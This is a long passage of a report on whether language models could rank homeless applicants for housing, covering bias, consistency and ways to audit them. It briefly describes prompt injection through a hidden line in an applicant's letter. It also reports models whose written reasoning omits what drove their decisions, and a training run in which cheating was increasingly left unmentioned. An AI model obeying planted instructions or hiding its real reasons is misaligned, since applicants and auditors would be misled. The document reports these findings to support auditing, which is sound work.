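Llama's answers contradicted each other least in all three groups and in a test on 500 emergency patients. Qwen's two runs agreed most closely in all four cases, but its answers contradicted each other most in three of them. Someone who checked only one of these measures could therefore pick a model that does badly on the other.

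As the number of households grew, agreement between runs improved because each household took part in more comparisons, but the share of contradictions stayed about the same. Pokharel and colleagues take that steady share as a sign that the models differ from a standard theoretical judge, who confuses only households with similar needs and so makes proportionally fewer contradictions in a larger group.

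Their test cannot show this, however, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the full set of households. For any judge, a random subset has on average the same share of contradictions as the whole. A community could therefore compare every pair among 30 randomly chosen people, which takes 435 judgements, and get a reasonable estimate of how often a model would contradict itself on the whole list.

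### Why did the rankings become more consistent?

Both studies tested Llama-3-8B, so a better model cannot fully explain the higher agreement. Between runs, the agreement of its rankings of single adults rose from a Spearman correlation of 0.25 (a tau of roughly 0.17) to a tau of 0.90. Both studies also compared the same share of pairs, so a small sample alone does not explain why the 2025 rankings were unstable.

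The 2025 prompt asked only for a choice in a fixed format. The 2026 prompt asked which household was more vulnerable, defined vulnerability, allowed a tie and asked for a short reason. The researchers found that asking for a reason improved consistency. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, to a low 0.1. They do not report how much each change contributed.

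The researchers kept revising the prompt to make the answers more consistent, so their figures show how consistent the answers can be with a carefully tuned prompt. Both runs also used the same wording, so the tau between them doesn't measure how much the choice of prompt matters. A community that wrote its own sensible prompt might get a different list, even if that list came out the same on every run.

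Sometimes a model's response gave one household as the decision, followed by an argument for the other. A second model, Qwen2.5, extracted the final choice from each full response, so the results depend on both models.

Under the new definition, the more vulnerable household is the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years *if it gets help now*. But a community that wants to house the most vulnerable usually cares about what would happen to them without help. Someone who would almost certainly stay homeless without help but do very well in a flat would rank low, even if the model followed the definition perfectly.

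The follow-up tested only consistency. It did not compare the new rankings with VI-SPDAT scores, placements or what later happened to people.

### Tests with newer models

Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. No published study seems to have repeated the St. Louis ranking with a current model. The closest evidence comes from emergency departments, where nurses rate how urgently patients need care, usually on a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index.

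*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on conversations between a nurse and a patient that language models had generated from real hospital records. The models' urgency ratings agreed only moderately with those nurses had recorded. Claude scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.40 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more. Claude rated 41% of patients as less urgent than the nurses had, and GPT-5.6 rated 37% as less urgent.

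Some of these disagreements may be the nurses' errors. The nurses had also seen the patients, whereas the models had only a simulated conversation. But the test suggests that even current models would not simply reproduce trained workers' judgements. It did not check whether the models gave the same ratings when asked again.

Young and Matthews (2026) did check this in *EQUITRIAGE*. Gemini 3 Flash changed only 0.4% of its urgency ratings when it rated the same cases again, but 11.7% when they switched the patient's gender and first name. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models they tested agree less with nurses, so asking for a reason, which helped in St. Louis, may not help elsewhere.

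In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 decide what kind of care callers to a medical helpline needed. It was right in 47% of 566 invented cases, and most of its errors sent people to more urgent care than necessary. It made largely the same errors in repeated runs, so consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct. Accuracy rose to 95% when the model answered questions from a nursing guideline and a fixed rule determined the care. The researchers were testing their own system on cases written to match that guideline, so the improvement may be smaller with real callers.

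Agencies that must keep data confidential can still use larger models. Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It scored 0.41, about the same as GPT-5.6. Another option is to train a small model on local data, as *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) did with a 7-billion-parameter model and anonymised emergency records. For homeless services, the harder part may be finding good training examples, since past decisions reflect the biases of the scores and staff behind them.

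### What would a stronger model settle?

A stronger model would probably contradict itself less and follow a definition of vulnerability more closely. It might also make better use of details that a points score ignores, such as how severe an illness is. Researchers could test this on the St. Louis records by checking whether the model's ranking predicts later harm among people who did not get housing.

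Even a much stronger model could not settle whether Ruth or Carl should get the flat, or recover information that a client withheld from the interviewer.

A more consistent model may also make small differences look more meaningful than they are. Of the 325 single adults in St. Louis, 175 had VI-SPDAT scores between 4 and 7. Many of them were tied, so the community needed a tie-breaking rule that everyone could see, such as who had waited longest. A language model's ranking puts all 175 in order. If that order is the same every time, staff may assume that the person in 80th place needs a home more than the person in 81st, even if there is no good reason for ranking one above the other.

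## Could a language model be biased or manipulated in the same ways?

A language model can respond to race even when the file has no race field. Researchers do not know whether this happens when a model ranks homeless people for housing. In their 2026 study of the St. Louis records, Pokharel and colleagues did not compare racial groups, and they warn that their consistency checks cannot detect a model that is biased in the same way every time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from emergency medicine, organ allocation, hiring and charity. In these tests, some models are biased against Black people and others, including some recent ones, favour them. There is much less research on manipulation.

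### How race gets into a file without a race field

An applicant's name or last address can suggest race, as can dialect if the file quotes the applicant. Caseworkers' notes can also introduce bias through their tone, which a tick on the VI-SPDAT doesn't have. One worker may write that a client "became aggressive" where another writes that he was frightened and raised his voice. Young and Matthews cite research that linked negative language in emergency psychiatric notes to later disparities in schizophrenia diagnoses. But none of the experiments below varied the wording of caseworkers' notes, so they don't show how much it matters for a model.

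Deleting names and addresses may not be enough to prevent bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) examined the internal activity of two small Google models as they processed hospital discharge notes. A single internal feature distinguished Black patients' notes from white patients' with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature also responds to references to African-American ethnicity, so explicit mentions in the notes may account for some of this result.

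Ordinary facts can also stand in for race. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. In the hospital data, white patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to come by ambulance, so the model could favour them without knowing anyone's race. The VI-SPDAT has the same weakness because it gives a point for emergency service use. Zhang's evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model and 220 records. The sentence about the ambulance also mentioned a delay in getting transport, which might matter medically.

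### Evidence from housing

The closest experiment concerns private renting. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, wrote each of 260 statements in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely ten downloadable models were to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

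When the speaker was a tenant, African American English made positive words such as "trustworthy" about 20% less likely on average, and negative words about 3% more likely. When the speaker was a neighbour, negative words became about 24% more likely. Nigerian Pidgin made "corrupt" 68% more likely for a tenant, but speakers of Nigerian Standard English did slightly better as tenants than speakers of standard American English. The models seem to respond to the prestige of a dialect as well as to race.

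These effects are only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Pidgin speakers were also more likely to be described with some pairs of opposites, such as "loud" and "quiet". The study measured word probabilities, not decisions, and the same description could lead to different decisions. A landlord may reject a tenant who seems "unstable", but a queue that puts vulnerable people first might move that person up.

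Other housing research looks at where models suggest people live. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites an audit in which GPT-4 steered home-seekers by race, and its default suggestions most resembled those it gave white people. Neither study covers the allocation of supported homes.

### Evidence from emergency triage

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a single phrase about a patient's background to 352 records of children in an emergency department. They instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such facts. The table shows how often one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rated a record differently with the phrase than without it.

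| Phrase added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 7% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 11% | 9% |
| Low-deprivation neighbourhood | 14% | 3% |
| High-deprivation neighbourhood | 7% | 7% |
| Speaks English | 14% | 5% |
| Needs an interpreter | 9% | 17% |
| Stable housing | 18% | 1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 3% | 16% |

Almost any added phrase changes some ratings, so the useful comparison is between rows. "Black" and "White" had nearly the same effect. Housing status had a far larger effect, and mentioning homelessness usually made the rating more urgent. That would not give one homeless person an advantage over another, but it might if one caseworker stressed a client's homelessness and another mentioned it only in passing.

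Larger models were not safer in tests reported by Aljohani and colleagues. Across all the phrases, 41% of ratings changed for both GPT-OSS-120B and a 27-billion-parameter medical model, compared with 16% for the small Qwen. Training Qwen on local triage cases cut its rate to 5%. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for a second medical model, so the highest rate may be above 41%.

Some older models responded to race. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same hospital records, varying the patient's race among six options and sex between two. Race made a statistically significant difference for five models but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the effect disappeared in two Claude 3 models but remained in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The differences did not always hurt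 Black patients. With the plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet rated Black women as more urgent than white women, with averages of 2.52 and 3.00 on a scale where 1 is most urgent.

Young and Matthews switched the person's gender instead of race, and their five models changed between 10% and 44% of ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent than an otherwise identical man about twice as often as the reverse. Hiding name, age and gender cut the share of ratings that Gemini 3 Flash changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, almost as low as when it rated the same case twice. Hiding a few fields can therefore work well when the bias comes from those fields, but it would do less about bias from dialect or a hostile note.

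A more urgent response is not always better. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. They more often directed patients labelled as Black or unhoused towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a similar pattern in ten models answering questions about patients with bowel conditions. Their odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 63% higher if the patient was Black and unhoused. Someone like Denise, who has heart failure and depression, could be worse off if a model attributed her heart symptoms to depression.

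### Reversed and null results

The largest effects of race in these experiments favour minorities. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 chat model choose 30,618 times which of two patients should get scarce help, such as a place on an intensive social work caseload. They stated each patient's race outright and told the model that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. A Black patient had a 66% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical white patient, and an Indigenous patient had an 81% chance. A high-status professional had a 31% chance of being chosen over an hourly worker.

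The model also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. A housing system that always listed the older application first could give that applicant a large advantage for no good reason.

When names were the only cue to a person's group, newer models showed almost no bias. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that 14 models favoured minorities when they rated appeals for money one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being first in a list of four affected the models' decisions about as much as, or more than, any name did.

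This null result is strongest for hiring. In the triage rankings, the researchers could not rule out a penalty of up to about a quarter of a place in a list of four. Names are also a weak signal, and a model unaffected by them might still be influenced by dialect.

The two studies differ in their models and in how they signalled race, but the form of the question may also matter. Gandhi and Balas forced a choice between patients with equal need, so even a slight preference could decide it. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models returned a tie whenever the applications were otherwise identical. Housing queues contain many near-ties, so a slight preference could change the order if the prompt bans ties.

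In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real waiting-list data to have three models choose among 15 compatible candidates for each of 20 kidneys. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose minority candidates more often than their share of the list would predict when the researchers left out blood type, height and weight. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so when the researchers included those facts. The researchers did not vary ethnicity alone, so other differences between candidates may explain some of these results.

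### A fixed penalty and a changing one

A bad question on the VI-SPDAT lowers a person's score by a known number of points, and a community that discovers the problem can correct the form. A model's bias has no fixed size, and a name may make no difference in most files but decide a close case. The effect can disappear with a new prompt, as it did in the Claude 3 models, or reverse with a new version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, called back people with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than people with Black-sounding names. None of the other 13 favoured white names. That is encouraging, but a community that tested its model last year cannot assume the result still holds after an update.

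### Can a better story move someone up the list?

Lukk's charity experiment is the best available evidence. Each model read appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. In one set of rent appeals, the writer had lost a job after months of weak sales, quit to look for better work, or been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. In another version, the writer who drank had since started treatment and was 30 days sober.

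The models favoured people whose hardship had an outside cause over people who seemed to have caused it themselves. The stated cause affected their decisions roughly ten times as much as race or gender did. When models divided $10,000 among several people, the racial gap was $36 if the appeals differed only in the name, and $121 if other details also varied, which hid the purpose of the test.

This preference conflicts with the way coordinated entry works. On the VI-SPDAT, losing a home through drinking adds a point, because addiction makes a person more vulnerable. A model that judged housing applicants as it judged these appeals would rank the same person lower. Applicants would soon learn to leave out the drinking or mention the treatment. A prompt that defines vulnerability, like the one in the 2026 St. Louis study, might prevent this, but nobody has tested whether it would.

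Lukk changed the cause of the hardship but not the quality of the writing, so the experiment does not show how much a fluent or emotional account would help. Pokharel and colleagues cite research in which models comparing texts tended to rank longer texts and their own output higher. If the same happens with case files, a long note would rank above a short one about an equally ill person, and applicants would gain by using the ranking model to help write their accounts.

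Writing help from AI could still make the process fairer by turning a few halting sentences from someone who writes little English into a clear account. But it could also invent dramatic details, and a caseworker with 40 clients might not notice. No published study seems to have measured either effect in housing applications.

When eloquence counts, it favours people with good English, a clear memory and a caseworker who has time to write. Case conferencing in King County already favoured clients with good advocates. Psychosis, brain injury and fear can all make it hard to tell a coherent story, so some of the people who most need a home would do worst. The VI-SPDAT is also less accurate when people withhold information, but a simple yes earns the same point however well the person tells their story.

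Free text can also contain instructions for the model. A letter attached to an application could include a line, perhaps invisible to a human reader, saying to rank the applicant first. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and may mistake part of a document for an instruction. A sum of points is immune because nothing on the form can change how the points are added. It is unknown how often such an attack would succeed in housing triage. Mount Sinai reported in November 2026 that drug advertisements can influence the treatments that models recommend, so even text unrelated to the patient can affect a decision.

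Most homeless applicants do not submit their own files, which limits their opportunity to manipulate a model. Caseworkers write the notes and upload the letters, and they are already tempted to inflate scores. It would be harder to prove that a caseworker had exaggerated through emphasis in a note than that they had added an extra tick to a form.

### What could a model notice that a checklist misses?

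Suppose an outreach worker writes that Denise sleeps sitting up because she can't breathe lying down, that her ankles are too swollen for her boots, and that she has stopped speaking to her friends. The VI-SPDAT would give her only one point for physical health. A language model could recognise signs of severe heart failure and possible depression, and suggest that she see a doctor soon.

Triage research gives this idea some support. Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should change a rating. Their locally trained model rated 90% of patients more urgent when the record mentioned severe pain, and all of them when it said they were having a seizure. It changed only about 5% of ratings in response to background facts, and the pain and seizure results show that this was not because it ignored everything the researchers added. But a seizure is much easier to spot than the slow decline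 of someone living in a park.

Lee and colleagues compared language models with conventional statistics on 580 Korean emergency patients whose urgency three experts had reassessed. Agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.60 for a language model with a plain prompt and 0.37 for logistic regression. It rose to 0.67 when the language model also saw 40 similar past cases. The language model could read text, but it also had general medical knowledge, while the regression had learned from only 689 patients, so its advantage over regression did not come from reading narrative alone.

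A model could also check answers against one another. If Walter says he has had no contact with the police but an outreach note mentions the officer at the bench, the model could prompt the interviewer to ask again. This would catch honest omissions as well as exaggeration. It could also expose things people had chosen to keep private, such as the medical problems the man in Toronto hid from shelter staff.

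Interviewing people in their own language may be the most practical of these ideas, since applicants could explain a complicated history without waiting for an interpreter. No published trial appears to have tested either this or automatic cross-checking in coordinated entry. A trial of interviews would need to check the translation and the ranking separately. In the children's triage test, stating that a family needed an interpreter made Qwen rate 17% of patients more urgent, even though nothing had been translated.

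## Why is a language model harder to audit than a points score, and which tests work?

Researchers and journalists could find the VI-SPDAT's faults because they had a published form, a fixed scoring rule, people's stored answers, and totals they could recompute and compare by race. All four become less useful when a language model reads a file and gives a verdict, though none disappears completely. The model's written reasons don't make up for this, because they can leave out whatever changed the decision. Several tests still work, and a few are easier to run on a model than on a caseworker.

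### What outsiders could do with the VI-SPDAT

Anyone could download the form and find specific faults in it. They could see that six illnesses earned the same single point as one, or that a question about trauma might put people off answering.

Because the scoring rule was fixed, an 8 meant the same in Portland, Roanoke and Seattle, so Wilkey and colleagues could pool scores from all three.

Agencies stored the answers as well as the totals, so researchers could later run analyses that nobody had considered at the time of the interviews. This allowed the Los Angeles team to give old answers new weights. Because each total was a plain sum, researchers could also trace a racial gap in totals to particular points, such as those for mental health and substance use.

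### What is left when a model reads the file

An agency can publish its prompt, and if it uses a downloadable model, anyone can also obtain the billions of numbers that make up the model. But reading the prompt or the numbers doesn't show how much a hospital stay counts toward a person's priority.

The rule is also less fixed. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different verdicts. Changes in wording or order can also alter the verdict. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes an experiment in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question often changed the model's answer, while its reasoning gave a logical-sounding justification that hid the real cause.

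A company can also change a model that runs on its own servers, and an agency that sends it files may not notice. Some companies offer dated versions, such as the GPT-4-0125-preview that Pokharel and colleagues used in their 2025 study, but eventually retire them. By contrast, when OrgCode changed the VI-SPDAT in 2020, it gave the new form a new number, and anyone could compare the two editions question by question.

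Stored case files are harder to share than stored questionnaire answers. A table of ticked boxes can still identify someone, but a caseworker's note about a man who sleeps behind a particular church is much more likely to. Like the St. Louis researchers, outside auditors may often have to choose between studying real files and testing the model an agency uses.

Comparing results by race is the test that still works best when a language model replaces a points score. If an agency stores each verdict along with the applicant's race, a researcher can compare average ranks as easily as average scores. But the researcher can't split the gap into sixteen conditions to see which ones produce it. Recomputing one person's result is also much harder. Walter could check his 7 points with only his own answers and a copy of the form, but to check his place in a pairwise ranking, he would need the model,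 the prompt and the files of everyone he was compared with.

### Can the model's reasons replace the form?

A model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives a verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that made a difference and correctly describes how those factors combined. A completed VI-SPDAT form meets that standard for its own score, because the score is calculated only from the points on the form.

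The reasons a language model gives for a decision often leave out factors that influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models screen job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decisions differed within a pair, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason.

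Some models disclose more than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and a reader can't tell from that statement whether the background affected its decision.

Models trained to reason at length give more faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models do, according to research summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). But Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when such models relied on a hint planted in the question, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Newer models may do better. An agency would still have to check faithfulness on its own task, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on the task as well as the model.

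Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop.

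This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, but released models have had a related problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the training reward and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A housing agency can't tell from a model's explanations whether this has happened. The agency could even cause the problem itself by training a model to give reasons that never mention race. Race might then disappear from the explanations but still affect the ranking.

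Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into something people can read. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, and it did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The two main models studied were fairly small, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, but the tools had worked in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model.

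Written reasons are still useful as guesses to check. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. Suppose a model puts Angela ahead of Denise and gives Angela's recent hospital stay as the decisive reason. The tester deletes the stay from Angela's file and asks again. If Angela still comes first, the stay was not decisive, though it may have been one of two reasons that were each enough on their own.

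### Repeated runs and contradiction counts

The easiest test is to have the model compare all 435 pairs among 30 representative files, using the exact prompt the agency plans to use. The tester counts the contradictions, then repeats the test to see whether the list changes.

Pokharel and colleagues explain that if the model often contradicts itself, collecting more comparisons will not help. If it rarely contradicts itself but two runs give different lists, they say, each run probably used too few pairs. In a simulation with 30 candidates and a fairly consistent judge, two runs had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.55 when each used a fifth of the pairs. Agreement rose steadily as the runs used more pairs, while the estimated rate of contradictions stayed the same.

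Their study put the two households in random order each time, which stops the order from always helping the same household but does not measure how much order matters. To measure that, the tester can show each pair in both orders, which takes 870 judgements, and count how often the preferred household changes. Repeating the test with two or three sensible rewordings of the prompt would show how much the list depends on the wording.

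None of this can detect a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### Files altered in one fact

To look for consistent bias, a tester copies each file, changes one fact, such as the applicant's name, and asks the model for a verdict on both versions. The verdict could be whether the applicant gets priority, or whether they rank ahead of another applicant, who must be the same both times.

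Some verdicts will flip by chance, so the number of flips means little on its own. Chance should flip about as many verdicts one way as the other, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would explain.

Arcuschin and colleagues built a program to find facts worth changing. A language model read 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and suggested factors that might influence the decisions. The program then tested each factor on up to 2,500 other files by writing versions with and without it. It discarded factors that the model under test cited as reasons. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to follow a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases.

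One factor it found was formal writing, which raised loan approvals by 3.3 percentage points in one Google model and 4.4 in another. No one has repeated this with housing files, but it would be an obvious test because caseworkers' notes vary widely in style.

Such searches can find causes that few people would guess. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of the code's variables. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1–2. The researchers warn that the explanations their system writes afterwards are often partly wrong, so an auditor should rely on the measured changes in the model's answers.

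The test finds only the effects of facts that a person or program selects to change. It is also hard to change only one thing. A new first name can suggest a different social class as well as a different race, and Arcuschin and colleagues' program sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors because the edits changed too much else.

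Changing the name also misses bias that comes from ordinary facts about a person. To find it, a tester could write two histories for the same person. In the first, Denise has heart failure and no doctor. In the second, she is just as ill but has a diagnosis, a prescription and a recent ambulance ride. If the model ranks the second version much higher, it is favoring access to care.

### How many files does the test need?

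Suppose that changing a racial cue turns 4% of verdicts against the applicant and 2% in the applicant's favour. The other 94% stay the same. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, meaning that a model with no bias would trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. If a and b are the two rates, the number of files is roughly

n = 7.85 × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

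The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding. The first number corresponds to the 5% level and the second to the 80% chance. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.02,

n = 7.85 × (0.06 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 = 7.85 × 149 ≈ 1,170

So the test needs about 1,170 files in two versions each, or 2,340 verdicts. The tester can expect about 70 flips, 47 against the applicant and 23 in favour. McNemar's test squares the difference and divides by the total, which gives 24²/70 = 8.2, well above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. If the split were by chance more even, say 43 to 27, the result would be only 3.7 and the tester would miss a real bias.

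| Verdicts turned against | Verdicts turned in favour | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 580 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,920 |
| 11% | 9% | 3,920 |

The last row has the same two-point difference as the second, but the test needs more than three times as many files because the model's verdicts flip more often in both directions. It is therefore worth reducing random variation first, for example by taking the majority verdict of several runs on each version.

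A single community may have too few files to detect bias. With only the 325 single adults in the St. Louis records, a test would have about a 31% chance of detecting the 4%-versus-2% bias. Communities could pool their results or write realistic invented files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for loans and university admissions. They could also show the invented files to anyone.

Testing many cues requires even more files. A tester who tries 20 harmless cues at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. Testers usually correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of cues, which raises the requirement in the main example from 1,170 files to about 2,230. The choice of formula affects the number of files less. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the plain version of the test needs fewer pairs than the stricter "exact conditional" version. *The paired A–Not A design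 within signal detection theory* explains how to do the calculation in G\*Power, a free program.

In a queue of 1,000 people with that cue in their files, a difference of two percentage points would mean about 20 fewer getting priority.

### Comparison with later outcomes

A model can give consistent verdicts that don't change with people's names, yet still put the wrong people first. To check for this, researchers need the model's verdicts and records of each person's race, the help they received and what happened to them afterwards. They can then calculate an AUC for each racial group among people who got no housing, and check how low the model ranked the people who came to harm.

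An agency could do this before putting the model into use, by running it on files from several years ago. It must first remove everything written after the original assessment. If a file still contains a note that the client later died, the test will overstate how well the model predicts deaths.

Following new applicants avoids that problem but takes a year or two. By then the company may have withdrawn the model, and the result would apply to a version nobody can use. An agency can avoid this by downloading a model and keeping it unchanged. Either way, the comparison has the same problems as it did with the VI-SPDAT and the Allegheny model. Housing prevents some of the harm, and the records miss people who never go to a hospital or shelter.

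### A simple formula fitted to the verdicts

Auditors can also try to recover something like a points score by fitting a short formula to the model's verdicts, as the St. Louis researchers did with rankings. They should then test the formula on files not used to fit it. If it predicts the verdicts on those files badly, its weights explain very little. Auditors should also repeat the procedure, because the most influential answers in St. Louis changed between runs.

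When facts tend to occur together, the formula may attribute the effect of one to another. For example, people with a hospital stay usually also have a diagnosis. The formula also can't represent anything that nobody coded, such as the tone of a note. Altered files are a better test in both cases because the tester controls what changes.

If a formula could predict nearly every verdict the language model gave, the agency would have to explain why it didn't publish the formula and use that instead. The main argument for a language model is that it can use details a checklist leaves out. Those details would lead to some verdicts that the formula predicted wrongly. But random variation and the effects of good writing would too, so the agency would need to find out which of these caused the differences.

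### How would the VI-SPDAT have done?

The VI-SPDAT would have passed most of these tests.

| Test | Result for the VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|
| Score the same answers again | Identical totals |
| Count contradictions | None, though many ties |
| Change the applicant's name | No effect |
| Fit a simple formula | Recovers the scoring rule |
| Compare with later harm | AUC of 0.54 in Los Angeles |

The points score's instability came from the interviews, and at least part of its racial gap probably came from who had a diagnosis, went to hospital or trusted the interviewer. Rescoring a finished form can't reveal any of that. A language model that reads the same interviews could pass the first four tests too and still be no better at finding the people in most danger. Agencies that use one would still need to interview some people twice and compare their answers with medical records.

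### Versions and logs

All these tests assume that the auditor knows which model produced a verdict, and from what. For every judgement, an agency would need to keep:

- the full text the model received, including the prompt and the order of the two households
- the model's exact version, its temperature and any other settings
- the complete response, with its reasoning
- the decision that the software extracted from that response, since the St. Louis researchers used a second model for this step
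- the date, and any later change by staff, with the reason.

A single ranking of all three St. Louis groups took about 180,000 judgements. A log of them would probably be a few gigabytes of text, which is cheap to store, but it would be as sensitive as the case files, so the agency would have to control who reads it.

A log can also expose ordinary mistakes. In the Minnesota case where a database kept replacing a woman's new answer with an old one, the wrong answer would have been visible in a copy of the model's input.

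To catch unannounced changes to the model, the agency could rerun its 30 test files every week and compare the 435 verdicts with earlier ones. It should first do this several times with a version it knows is unchanged, to learn how many verdicts normally differ. A sudden jump in that number would be a reason to stop and repeat the other tests. A shift of two percentage points in how the model treats race would be too small to notice this way, so the agency would also need to repeat the test on 1,170 files whenever it adopted a new version.

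### What an auditor can't do with a caseworker

A tester can send a model two versions of a file as separate requests, and the model will have no memory of the first when it judges the second. A caseworker who judged 1,170 files twice would get tired or notice the same files with different names. Researchers can divide the altered files among many caseworkers, but differences between the workers add noise. And researchers can't rerun last month's case conference with a different name on one file.

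Caseworkers' explanations may also be incomplete, and nobody can test what an interviewer in 2016 would have written if the client had been white. An agency that has kept a downloadable model, its settings and its files can run that kind of test on the model years later. A logged, unchanging model might therefore be easier to audit than caseworkers' judgement, though it would be harder to audit than a points score.

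Communities began using the VI-SPDAT in 2013. Although it was easy to audit, the first peer-reviewed test appeared only in 2018, and some places were still replacing the tool in 2025 and 2026. An agency could finish the repeated runs, the contradiction count and the altered-file tests on a language model within days, before ranking any real applicants.

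## Which triage tasks could be given to a language model, and under what rules?

A language model could do several other jobs in coordinated entry with less risk than ranking people. The risk depends mostly on whether anyone would notice a mistake. If a model drafts a form and gets Walter's age wrong, he can point it out, but neither he nor his caseworker can tell if it ranks him 80th when he should be 60th.

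### Seven tasks

| Task | What a mistake could do | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | A client misunderstands a question or holds back an answer | Nobody, because there is no record of the missing answer |
| Summarising case notes | An illness or a threat drops out of the summary | The worker who wrote the notes, but not a new one who reads only the summary |
| Filling in a form | A wrong answer adds or removes a point | The client, if the agency shows them the form |
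| Checking eligibility papers | A client misses a home they qualify for, or applies for one they can't have | The landlord notices a wrong yes, but usually nobody notices a wrong no |
| Explaining a result | A client gives up on a correction they could have won | Nobody, unless someone compares the explanation with the record |
| Matching people to vacancies | A client gets an unsuitable offer, or never hears of a suitable flat | The client notices a bad offer but not a missing one |
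| Ranking | Someone waits months longer, or never gets a home | Almost nobody |

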